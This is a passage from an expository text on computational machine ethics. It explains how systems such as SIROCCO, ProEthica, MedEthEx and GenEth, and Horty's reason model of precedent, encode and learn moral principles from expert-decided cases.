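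How "proceed without the costly analysis" is read could determine whether telling the regulators about the risk seems compulsory or forbidden for Engineer A. Provision II.1.c forbids engineers to reveal facts without the client's consent, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. If II.1.a applies and the regulators are an appropriate authority, the code requires him to tell them, so the exception covers him. If II.1.a does not apply, and no law or other provision allows the disclosure, telling them may be a breach of confidence.

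A precedent could help here. In an invented example, the case base contains an opinion about an old footbridge. The engineer recommended an inspection, the client refused to pay for it, and the engineer finished the job without telling anyone about the danger. The board found that he had violated II.1.a, so the encoder linked the provision to the recommendation, the refusal, the danger and his failure to report it.

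In the first transcription of the flood case, as in the footbridge case, an engineer recommends a precaution and the client then rejects it. SIROCCO could therefore retrieve the footbridge opinion and suggest II.1.a through the opinion's link to it. The second transcription would have much less in common with the footbridge case, so the program might well fail to retrieve the precedent.

Even when a program retrieves a relevant precedent, the hardest part is still left to the user. People could already fall from the footbridge, while the flood damage depends on future tides and storms. The user must decide whether that difference is important enough to make II.1.a inapplicable. The board raised this issue when it asked about conditions that "have not yet occurred." Suggesting the precedent is useful because the user then knows what to compare the flood with.

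The order of events matters too. The duty to notify under II.1.a arises when someone overrules the engineer. If Engineer A had described the risk to the regulators with his client's consent before Client B declined the study, his silence afterwards would look different from that of an engineer who had never told them. A list of the same facts without times could not distinguish these situations. Recording the times would therefore plausibly improve retrieval, and McLaren and Ashley later tested whether it did.

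### Whether the links and the times helped

McLaren analysed a large set of professional ethics cases and tested whether the board's links could help to predict which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem. His main test was an *ablation experiment*, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse the rest performs. He compared SIROCCO with a version that did not use the operationalization information, and found evidence that this information helped the program to predict what was relevant. This is a fairly direct test of his hypothesis, because the two versions were otherwise the same. If SIROCCO had only benefited from a good transcription language, the version without the links should have done about as well.

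SIROCCO also outperformed a full-text retrieval program, which searches the words of the opinions. This comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for hand encoding, since text search requires no encoders. But it is harder to interpret, because the programs differed both in how they represented the facts and in whether they used the links. The result alone does not show how much of SIROCCO's advantage came from the transcription and how much from the board's citations. McLaren attributes part of the advantage to the linked principles and case citations, and the ablation experiment supports this.

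The trade-off was familiar from legal research. Daniels and Rissland, in *A Case-Based Approach to Intelligent Information Retrieval*, observe that full-text systems can search any opinion that exists in electronic form, but they cannot reason about the cases, and they define relevance by general methods such as statistical measures. A case-based program can assess relevance much more precisely, but only for the cases someone has prepared. In the flood example, a text search for "sea level" would miss the footbridge opinion, which presumably never mentions the sea, and could return a dozen opinions about coastal projects that don't involve an overruled engineer.

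In *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, McLaren and Ashley (2011) report an evaluation in which representing the times of events did not help SIROCCO find relevant provisions and cases. They still thought that similar representations were likely to be useful for legal narratives, where the order of events can also decide whether someone broke a rule.

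This negative result is awkward for the expert-encoding view, because an expert could give excellent reasons for recording the order of events, including that II.1.a depends on it. Yet a feature can matter for the final judgement and add little to the search for precedents, perhaps because cases with the same events usually have them in much the same order. For example, an engineer usually gives an opinion before being overruled. If so, the order might still be worth recording for a program that tries to decide whether someone violated the code, but SIROCCO leaves that decision to its users. The result suggests that builders should test each layer of an encoding before they pay people to apply it to hundreds of cases.

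### What the published decisions save

With SIROCCO, the encoder no longer has to supply the principles herself, because she can copy a moral judgement that an authorised body made in public. If a user objects that provision II.1.a has nothing to do with refused inspections, she can refer him to that body's opinion.

The encoders may not need to be ethicists either. McLaren and Ashley designed SIROCCO to help "ordinary case enterers" put the facts of written cases into a form the program could process. This is a sensible division of labour, with the experts on the board deciding which principles apply and less specialised people transcribing the facts. But the two tasks aren't fully separate. In the flood case, whether Client B refused the study or postponed it looks like a question of fact, and the answer can determine which provisions seem relevant.

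People still have to identify the links as well. A citation in an opinion shows that the board considered a provision relevant, but not which facts made it relevant. A paragraph that cites II.1.a may mention eight facts, of which perhaps three led the board to that provision. The board sometimes says which ones, and where it doesn't, the encoder has to reconstruct its reasoning from the text.

If a careful person needs two hours to transcribe one opinion and its links, the nearly 650 opinions available by 2021 would take about 1,300 hours. That is most of a working year, and far more time than the lung program PUFF needed from its expert. Ten new opinions a year would add only about twenty hours, which a professional society could easily manage. The two-hour figure is only an assumption, but even at five hours per opinion, the annual additions would be a small project.

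An engineer with a problem still has to transcribe it before SIROCCO can search for precedents, and she does not yet have a board opinion to show her which facts matter. She also has a stake in the outcome. If she would rather not quarrel with Client B, she may sincerely describe his refusal as a postponement, and the program will then look for precedents about postponed studies. A teacher can check a student's transcription and use the mistakes for discussion, but an engineer working alone has nobody to check hers.

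The savings also may not extend to ethics more generally. The engineers' board is unusual in having decided hundreds of cases under a written code and published its explanations. No comparable archive exists for questions such as whether Rick should tell his mother about his father's affair. In such cases the encoder would have to supply the principles again, as McLaren and Ashley did for Truth-Teller.

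### Experts as editors

Researchers are still building on this approach. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) presents a tool for professional ethics committees that builds on McLaren's idea of defining principles through specific cases and also uses the decisions of the NSPE board. The main difference is that a large language model drafts the description of each case, so the expert reviews and edits the encoding instead of writing it.

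The descriptions have nine kinds of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they relate, restricts what the model may enter under each heading. Like SIROCCO's limited language, it is meant to prevent two cases from using incompatible terms for the same thing.

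Rauch and Weber demonstrate the tool on NSPE Case 24-2, about an engineer who uses artificial intelligence in design work. The draft contained 49 entries for the context, 74 for principles and other norms, and 10 for actions and events, plus 18 temporal and causal links. The entries add up to 133, but the paper gives a total of 134. The user who reviewed the draft edited five definitions, approved three new classes for the vocabulary and adjusted one causal chain.

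These are very few changes to such a long description. The draft may have been nearly right, but people reviewing a plausible draft may also accept entries they would never have written themselves. Rauch and Weber do not compare the result with a description an expert wrote from scratch. They also don't report how long the review took, so the method probably saves labour, but we don't know how much. The difference between reviewing entries and writing them matters for the argument about accountability, because an editor who approved 133 entries in one sitting has a weaker claim to have judged each of them.

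The draft also includes things that encoders easily forget, such as alternatives that the engineer had not pursued. The tool listed five, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. A reviewer can strike out an unrealistic option but may still miss one that the model left out.

The retrieval results give some further support to structured descriptions. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested on 119 board cases whether the program could recover the precedents that the board had cited. The structured methods recovered them at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection. They also did better than a method that compares the *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) of whole sections. With the structured methods, a user can trace a similarity to particular components,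 such as a shared principle or a similar role, and dispute it if it seems superficial.

The multiples are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the program lists ten of the 118 other cases, random selection would recover about 8 per cent of the cited precedents on average, so 3 to 8 times that rate would be roughly 25 to 68 per cent. A program at the low end would be an occasionally useful assistant, and one at the high end would be quite a good one. The citations are also an imperfect standard, since a board cites enough precedents to support its argument and may leave out others that are just as relevant. A program that found one of these would get no credit for it.

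Rauch's doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), adds a study of users. Evaluators with engineering training judged each of the tool's five ways of presenting an analysis helpful. This is encouraging for a tool meant to support deliberation. But like the ethicists' grades for Truth-Teller, the evaluators' approval does not test the encoding itself, because a helpful analysis can still contain a wrong label.

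Experts also prepare cases to test language models. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of tests for moral reasoning, includes expert-written cases adapted from literature and news case studies. In one scenario, the strongest students at a chess academy have come to rely on an AI system's advice, while those in the evening classes hardly get to use it. The scenario is written in ordinary prose, so the model being tested has to identify dependence and unequal access as possible concerns.

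In ProEthica, human reviewers also control the vocabulary that all the cases share. An expert's time is probably best spent on this, because a badly defined class can distort many later comparisons, as a misplaced reason can in Truth-Teller's hierarchy. The reviewer of Case 24-2 approved three new classes, and those decisions may well have mattered more than the rest of the review.

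## The view that people should name the duties and a program should learn their weights

An expert can list the duties that conflict in a case and give the right answer without being able to state a general principle for which duty should prevail. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program to find that principle. They argue that ethicists who disagree about theories still agree about many particular cases. If the ethicists supply the duties and the verdicts, a program can search for a principle that yields all the verdicts, possibly one that nobody has stated before.

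The Andersons began with a simpler program, JEREMY, named after Jeremy Bentham. It asked its user how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person affected (from 2 down to −2) and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2), multiplied the two numbers and added up the products. The Andersons gave up Bentham's theory because it can justify killing one person to save five, but kept the idea of grading. They replaced the theory with W. D. Ross's, which has several duties that can override each other. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, which the Andersons thought would let people rationalise whatever they wanted to do.

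### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of medical dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

The three duties are nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably allow severe, preventable harm. Trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully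 autonomous and +1 if she does not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

Three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal combine to make 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them.

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Correct action |
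|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
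| 4. Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The numbers are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The program uses the differences between the two actions' scores. In case 1, the scores for accepting minus those for trying again are −2 − 2 = −4, −2 − 2 = −4 and 2 − (−1) = 3. Accepting scores much worse on the first two duties and better on autonomy, and the ethicists still prefer it.

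### The rule that the program found

MedEthEx uses *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The rules must cover every positive example and no negative one. Here a positive example is a pair of actions with the better one first, and swapping the two gives a negative example. The learned rule consists of four clauses, and one action is preferable to another if any clause is true. Writing ΔN, ΔB and ΔA for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and leaving out bounds that exclude nothing, the clauses are:

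1. ΔA ≥ 3
2. ΔN ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
3. ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
4. ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

The first clause covers all nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, and the worker should accept every one. For the other nine, the rule gives these answers:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | Treatment would not improve quality of life | Would improve it somewhat | Would improve it significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
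| No harm from refusing | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Under this principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or the loss of a large benefit. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated it explicitly before. The principle fits Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, but it is more exact because it specifies when a lost benefit is serious enough to matter.

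The distinction between full and partial autonomy was already in the scale because an ethicist had decided that it deserved its own number. The program added the trade-off among the other cases. It also gave the right answer in the 14 cases it had not seen, which is a good result from only four examples. But Anderson and colleagues took the correct answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own project, so the 14 cases test whether the rule extends one set of opinions consistently, not whether other ethicists share those opinions.

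### Why adding up weighted duties fails

It would be simpler to give each duty a fixed weight and choose the action with the higher total. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe MedEthEx as doing exactly this, and *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) gives the same account. Anderson and colleagues, however, reject fixed linear weights as not expressive enough, and two of their training cases are enough to show why. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for the three duties. The verdicts in cases 1 and 3 require:

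$$3a > 4n + 4b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2n + 2b > 2a$$

The second inequality means *n* + *b* is greater than *a*, so 4*n* + 4*b* is greater than 4*a*. The first inequality would then make 3*a* greater than 4*a*, which is impossible for a positive weight.

The proof is sound, but it depends on the numbers in the table. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 4, 2 and 3 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, but on the scale it is only one step above a doubtful one. So the need for a more complicated rule comes partly from the choice of scale.

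### Who enters the numbers

Like Truth-Teller, which cannot read Victor's story, MedEthEx cannot read a patient's. A person has to judge how much harm is likely, how much the treatment would help and how free the patient's decision is. The obvious objection is that the Andersons have only replaced the work of listing reasons with the work of grading them.

An invented case shows how much the decision depends on these grades. A woman with a deep cut refuses stitches because she is in pain and afraid of needles. Without them the wound will probably become infected, but her quality of life will otherwise be the same. The nurse enters (+1, 0, −1) for trying again to persuade her and (−1, 0, +1) for accepting her refusal. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, −2), which satisfies clause 3. The reverse, (−2, 0, 2), satisfies no clause, so the nurse should try again.

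Suppose a second nurse thinks infection is unlikely and enters 0 for harm. Accepting minus trying again is then (0, 0, 2), so clause 2 applies and the advice is to accept. A third nurse agrees about the infection but knows that the woman has refused needles all her life, and regards this as a settled choice. She enters +2 for autonomy, so clause 1 applies and the advice is again to accept. All three nurses use the same learned rule, and most of their moral disagreement is about what to enter.

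Anderson and colleagues answer that getting data is a problem for artificial intelligence in general, and that an advisory program can ask its user for what it needs. Health-care workers usually know enough to judge whether a duty is involved and how strongly. MedEthEx helps them by asking questions about the case and using a network of possible answers to set a level for each duty. The network is built with ethicists' knowledge, which they supply once for each type of dilemma.

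This reply is reasonable for harm, because a nurse may know the infection rate for untreated cuts. It is less convincing for autonomy, because the three nurses may still disagree about whether a lifelong fear of needles is a value or an obstacle to choosing freely, even after a questionnaire has made them consider the same things, such as pain, fear and long-held values.

The Andersons' robot reduces the labour further, because a few entries support many decisions. In EthEl, a system for reminding patients to take their medicine, a supervisor (normally a physician) enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, and the same two facts about the benefit of taking it. The robot, Nao, then calculates the levels of the duties itself as time passes (Anderson and Anderson, 2010, *Robot Be Good*). It reminds the patient when reminding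 is preferable under the principle, and emails the supervisor only when the patient could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit.

But the principle changed along the way. In the *Robot Be Good* version, a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare, even if the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. MedEthEx would accept the man's refusal of his antibiotic on religious grounds, but a robot following the later version would challenge it. The program could automate its entries partly because it no longer had to judge whether a refusal was fully autonomous, which is the hardest judgement to automate.

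### GenEth and the missing feature

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GenEth*, starts with none and builds the list in a dialogue with an ethicist. She enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, grades them and says which action is preferable. For each feature there is a duty either to maximise it (respect for autonomy) or to minimise it (harm). The program then learns a principle of the same form as before:

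$$p(a_1,a_2) \leftarrow (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \land \dots \land \Delta d_m \ge v_{1,m}) \lor \dots \lor (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{n,1} \land \dots \land \Delta d_m \ge v_{n,m})$$

Here Δd₁ is the difference in how well actions a₁ and a₂ satisfy the first duty, and each *v* is a lower bound. The program begins with bounds so low that every action is preferable to every other. It raises them until the rule excludes all the negative cases, and adds another clause whenever the higher bounds leave a positive case uncovered.

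The program can also detect that a description is incomplete. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, the same action can't be right in one and wrong in the other. When two such cases get opposite verdicts, either one verdict is mistaken or the cases differ in an unrecorded feature or in the degree of a recorded one. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist supplies the difference.

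Two of the Andersons' examples about a car that can take control from its driver show how this could work. In one, the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. In the other, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the car should not take over. Suppose the ethicist had recorded only whether each action respects the driver's autonomy and the speed limit, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. In both cases, taking control would score (−1, +1) and leaving the driver alone would score (+1, −1), so the opposite verdicts would contradict each other.

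The ethicist could resolve the contradiction by adding a feature, the prevention of imminent harm to persons, which is present only on the way to hospital. She could also widen the scale for speeding, so that "greatly exceeding" scores 2 instead of 1. Either change would be enough, though the Andersons' own coding includes both. The new feature alone would imply that the trip to hospital excuses the speeding, while the wider scale alone would imply that moderate speeding is tolerable whether or not anyone is ill.

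GenEth is therefore a partial method for discovering reasons. It can show that a reason is missing and identify the two cases that the reason must distinguish, which Truth-Teller could not do for an encoder who had forgotten one. It does not name the reason, and when several would fit, the two verdicts do not determine which is correct. It also reveals a missing reason only when cases contradict each other. If every speeding driver in the case base were on the way to hospital, no contradiction would prompt anyone to add the hospital trip as a reason.

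In Anderson and Anderson's worked example, the ethicist adds the feature about harm when she enters the hospital case, before any contradiction arises. The program does infer the direction of each duty. If a feature is present in the preferable action, the program infers a duty to maximise it, and if the feature is absent, a duty to minimise it. This method can go wrong when duties conflict. If the first case had been the driver who weaves in and out of his lane, where the car should take over, the method would have produced a duty to *minimise* respect for autonomy. The ethicist sees the duties on a confirmation screen and could presumably correct this one.

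### A principle from six driving cases

From six cases, GenEth produced a principle for the car. One action is preferable to another if at least one of the following is true:

- it is better at staying in lane;
- it is better at preventing a collision;
- it is better at preventing imminent harm to persons;
- it is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most slightly worse at preventing harm;
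- it is at most slightly worse in staying in lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

This principle fits all six cases, but the car cannot use it to choose when a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child and the automatic control would keep the car in lane and hit her. Taking control is preferable by the first condition, and leaving the driver alone is preferable by the third, so the principle ranks each action above the other.

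Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted car might have to do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding the case of the swerving driver would force the program to tighten the first condition. But someone has to think of that case first, and a principle can fit all its training cases and still contain a mistake this serious. GenEth's help system suggests what type of case might refine the principle, which should make such omissions less likely.

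### What five ethicists thought of the answers

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the system's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases and the rest were new. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent.

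One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and she agreed with the system every time. Without her, the others agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. Two of them disagreed with it on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. There was no question on which a majority disagreed with the system, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the questions.

These good results support the Andersons' claim that ethicists often agree about cases in narrow areas. They are weaker evidence of what the program learned, because the 88 per cent includes the training questions, whose verdicts it had already been given. One new question was about a driver who is mildly exceeding the speed limit. If "mildly" counts for even one step on the scale and nobody is in danger, the printed principle calls for taking control of the car from him, which is at least debatable.

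The ethicists also judged the actions, not the numbers. Two of them could agree that the car should take over but grade the danger differently or have different features in mind. The method requires more agreement than the test measured. According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), which describes a later agent based on GenEth, ethicists must agree on the relevant features, the relative levels of satisfaction or violation, and the preferable action. Anderson and Anderson say that ethicists often agree on the features. They see an advantage even when ethicists disagree, because the program then shows whether the disagreement is over the features, the degrees or the relative weights, so the ethicists know what to discuss.

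People disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons point out that this is a sensitive matter in which people are less likely to want a machine to act. They hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that not acting is also a moral decision, and that it gives up whatever good the machine could have done. For example, the car can only take control or leave the driver alone, so abstaining is the same as leaving the driver alone.

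### Learning rules for a chatbot

Dyoub and colleagues apply rule learning to a customer-service chatbot. Companies' codes of conduct require honesty or empathy, but such requirements are too general to determine what a chatbot may tell a customer about a diet product. The researchers write the few clear rules by hand, for example that giving incorrect information is unethical, and let a program learn the more detailed ones. They use *answer set programming*, a logical language suited to rules with exceptions because it allows conclusions that hold unless something defeats them.

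A trainer types in customers' questions and the chatbot's replies, with a verdict on each reply. In the first example, the chatbot recommends a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. The trainer marks this as unethical, and the program learns the rule that every answer is unethical. The second reply gives supporting evidence and is marked acceptable, so the program narrows its rule to answers that lack evidence. The third tells the customer that she will get fat without the product, and the trainer marks it as unethical because it exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief and is marked acceptable. The program then adds a second rule, that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

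The program tries and revises rules quickly, but it can only build them from three conditions that the researchers chose in advance: missing evidence, false beliefs and exploited emotions. Unlike GenEth, it cannot request a fourth. This limit matters even in the small example, because Dyoub and colleagues consider it acceptable to appeal to a customer's emotions but unethical to manipulate her through fear or sadness. A single condition for exploited emotions does not distinguish the two, so after the fourth example the program's rules would allow a frightening but truthful reply.

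Their preliminary experiment used a small set of examples, and they left trials in real conversations for later. They did not compare the rules with ethicists' judgements, so they have no figure to compare with GenEth's 88 per cent. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) extends the approach to a system that evaluates conversations. The system takes its facts from an organisation's code of conduct and from real situations, and learns a new rule when no existing rule fits.

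More recent work keeps the idea of grading duties but changes how a program combines them. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) uses weighted arguments and discusses an algorithm that learns a model of society's preferences and combines those preferences when a dilemma arises. That algorithm would replace the ethicists' consensus with the opinions of a much larger group.

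## The view that each decision should fix which reasons outweigh which

GenEth's principle for the car ranked actions even in situations that no ethicist had considered, and it contradicted itself about the driver swerving to avoid a child. In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed a more cautious way to collect moral knowledge. They modelled it on the common law, in which courts develop much of the law one dispute at a time, without first ranking every legal reason against every other. Each court gives a reason for its decision, and later courts must respect the ranking of reasons that the decision implies.

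*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023), a talk with the same title as the 2022 paper, describes how people could build up a body of normative information in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". One application is a robot childminder. Suppose, to invent some details, that on Monday a mother lets her daughter have a snack an hour before dinner because the girl missed lunch. On Wednesday the girl badly wants to play outside, but her father keeps her indoors because she has a cough. Neither parent has written a policy on food or illness, and each decided separately, based on the facts of one afternoon. The robot can now rank a missed lunch above an approaching dinner, and a cough above a wish to play. It has no ranking of a missed lunch against a cough, and the parents need not supply one until the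 question comes up.

Horty had already argued in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that courts are best understood as producing a shared ranking of reasons rather than making and amending rules. The difference matters for a machine. If the mother had laid down the rule "a child who missed lunch gets a snack", the robot would have to give the girl a snack even when the only one in the house contains nuts and she is allergic to them, unless somebody had added an exception. A ranking of a missed lunch above an approaching dinner would not require this, because it does not cover allergies.

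Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, explains that this interests computer scientists because encoding norms by hand and learning them from data each lack some desirable property, such as scalability or transparency. In a hybrid based on precedent, people would supply decisions instead of general norms, and the program would transparently work out what each decision implies.

### The reason model

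Horty's formal account of precedent, the reason model, builds on the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's theory of how earlier decisions bind later courts. It describes cases by factors. The definitions below are from Canavotto's paper "Inconsistent Precedents and Deontic Logic", in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023).

Every factor favours one of two sides. In a lawsuit these are the plaintiff and the defendant, and in Victor's dilemma they would be telling the client and staying silent. A *fact situation* is a set of factors. A reason for a side is a non-empty set of factors that all favour that side, so in this model one reason may combine several considerations. A precedent consists of:

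- a fact situation *X*;
- an outcome, which is a decision for one side;
- the reason *R* on which the court based the outcome, made up of factors that are present in *X* and favour the winning side.

The decision ranks reasons. Let *U* be any reason for the losing side and *V* any reason for the winning side. The precedent ranks *V* above *U* under the following condition:

$$U < V \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq V$$

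The first part means that the opposing factors in *U* were all present in the case, so the court decided as it did despite them. The second part means that *V* contains at least the factors the court relied on. If the right to know was enough to outweigh a lost fee, then the right to know plus another factor on the same side is enough too.

A collection of precedents is *inconsistent* if it ranks some reason above an opposing one and also below it. A court may decide a new case for a given side on a given reason only if adding that decision leaves the collection consistent.

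With ten factors on each side, each side has 1,023 possible reasons, which makes 1,046,529 pairs of opposing reasons, too many for any expert to rank. Suppose a court decides a case with three opposing factors on the strength of a single factor. The decision ranks all 512 reasons that include that factor above the 7 reasons that the opposing factors can form. This saves an expert from ranking 3,584 pairs, or about a third of one per cent of the total.

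### A worked example

An ethics board considers a lawyer in roughly Victor's position. Two factors favor telling the client about the lawyer's inexperience, the client's right to know (p1) and future goodwill (p2). One favors staying silent, the financial loss the lawyer would suffer (c1). The board decides that the lawyer must tell the client, citing the client's right to know. This decision places p1 above c1, and p1 and p2 together above c1, but it does not place p2 alone above anything.

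The board then hears a second lawyer's case. The client's right to know (p1) and the financial loss (c1) are present again. There is no goodwill to gain, but the truth would cause distress (c2), which favours silence. The board has four possible decisions.

| Decision and reason | Ranking it would add | Consistent with the precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell, because of p1 | p1 above c1, above c2, and above both together | Yes |
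| Stay silent, because of c1 | c1 above p1 | No |
| Stay silent, because of c2 | c2 above p1 | Yes |
| Stay silent, because of c1 and c2 together | c1 and c2 together above p1 | Yes |

The second row contradicts the precedent, because the first decision ranked the right to know above the financial loss. The last two rows do not, because distress was absent from the first case and the board has never compared it with anything. The board can therefore reach either verdict here, but it cannot justify silence by the financial loss alone. If the distress were also absent, only c1 would weigh against p1, so the board would have to require the lawyer to tell.

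A board that prefers silence has to choose its reason carefully, because the two permitted reasons affect later cases differently. Suppose a third lawyer would lose no money, so his case contains only p1 and c2. If the board in the second case relied on distress alone, it ranked c2 above p1 and must now allow the third lawyer to stay silent. If it relied on distress and financial loss together, it has not decided whether distress alone is enough, and it may decide either way. The shorter reason settles more cases at once, so a cautious board would give the fuller one.

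The reason given in the first case matters just as much. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) compares the reason model with Horty's *result model*, in which a precedent shows only that all the factors for the winning side together outweigh all those against it. Under the result model, the first decision shows that p1 and p2 together outweigh c1, but not whether p1 alone would. The second lawyer has no goodwill to gain, so the board could then justify his silence by the financial loss alone. The precedent constrains the board more in the reason model only because someone recorded that the right to know was sufficient.

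### What the ranking does and does not imply

A program that uses either model can leave a case undecided, which MedEthEx's learned principle for treatment refusals never did. Liu and colleagues represent the model as a classifier, a function that assigns each set of factors to an outcome, with a third value for cases in which both outcomes are consistent with the precedents. In their trade-secrets example, the plaintiff had taken security measures, but the defendant obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff. The court found for the plaintiff because of the deception, even though the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. If a later case has the same factors except the disclosure, the plaintiff must win again. If the defendant instead bribed an employee to learn about a product that anyone could reverse-engineer, the precedent does not apply,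 and a judge is free to develop the law in either direction. A moral adviser could naturally ask a person when it reaches this third value.

The model also does not infer new rankings from chains of decisions. Suppose one board ranks the right to know above financial loss, a second ranks distress above the right to know, and a third ranks goodwill above distress. These decisions do not establish that goodwill outranks financial loss, because the definition requires a single precedent in which goodwill defeated financial loss. A later board could rank financial loss above goodwill without inconsistency. This seems sensible if different people made each comparison about different facts, but it means that the collection needs more decisions before it settles much.

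The model is less cautious in assuming that adding a factor for the winning side can never weaken that side's case. In Truth-Teller, Victor's selfish hope of goodwill weakened his case for telling, but in the reason model it can only help or make no difference. Shelly Kagan's warning about adding up factors applies here too, because the model avoids fixed numerical weights but still assumes that a factor favors the same side whatever other factors are present. If the hope of goodwill does weaken the case for an honest act, the program will extend the first decision to cases where it should not apply.

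### Factors that come in degrees

In the basic model, a factor is either present or absent. A lawyer who would lose an hour's fee and one who would lose his practice both have c1, so a ruling about the first would bind the second. Truth-Teller's criticality labels addressed this problem. An encoder can avoid it by using separate factors for minor and ruinous losses, but somebody then has to decide how large a loss counts as ruinous.

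An example in Canavotto's paper on inconsistent precedents shows that whether two decisions conflict can depend on which factor is used to describe them. A lecturer gives Ann extra time for her homework because she will be at a conference all week. He later refuses Bob, who will be at a conference on Thursday and Friday, and Bob complains that Ann's situation was similar. If the factor is "at a conference before the deadline", and nothing else counts against Bob, the refusal contradicts the earlier decision. If the factor is "away for the whole week", the two decisions are compatible. Bob and the lecturer could accept every definition in the reason model and still disagree about which factor to use.

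Recording the number of days seems better than either label. Researchers in AI and law call such a quantity a dimension, and Horty extended the reason model to include dimensions. The extension had an unexpected defect. *Formalising jurisprudence* illustrates it with a case about fiscal domicile, the country where a person counts as resident for tax. Someone has been abroad for 36 months, and the court finds that his domicile has changed because he was away for more than a year. This decision should bind later courts only for absences of at least 36 months in the result model, but for any absence longer than a year in the reason model, since that was the court's stated reason. Horty found, however, that the two models become the same once dimensions are included, so the stated reason no longer constrains later courts.

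This can happen under the earlier definition. Suppose the next person was abroad for 24 months. The tax authority can argue against a change of domicile because he was away for no more than 24 months. That reason did not hold in the precedent, where the absence was 36 months, so the first court did not decide that other reasons outweighed it, and the second court may accept it without inconsistency. Any absence shorter than 36 months gives the authority a new reason of this kind. If the absence is 40 months, "no more than 40 months" was already true in the precedent and was outweighed there, so the precedent binds the second court. What the first court said about a year makes no difference in either case.

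This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn morality from decisions in which the stakes vary. Suppose a client was likely to lose €50,000, and an ethics board required disclosure because the client could lose more than €1,000. If the stated threshold has no effect, that decision wouldn't require disclosure to a later client who could lose €49,000. In *Modifying the reason model*, Horty suggested a repair that keeps the reason model distinct from the result model even with dimensions. Prakken (2021) examined Horty's earlier version and a rival one by Adam Rigoni, and proposed an alternative that can express less but is arguably easier to apply. The last chapter of *The logic of precedent* (Horty, 2025) returns to dimensions and magnitudes. There is more than one workable way to treat degrees, and the builder's choice affects which later cases a decision controls.

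### Precedents that already conflict

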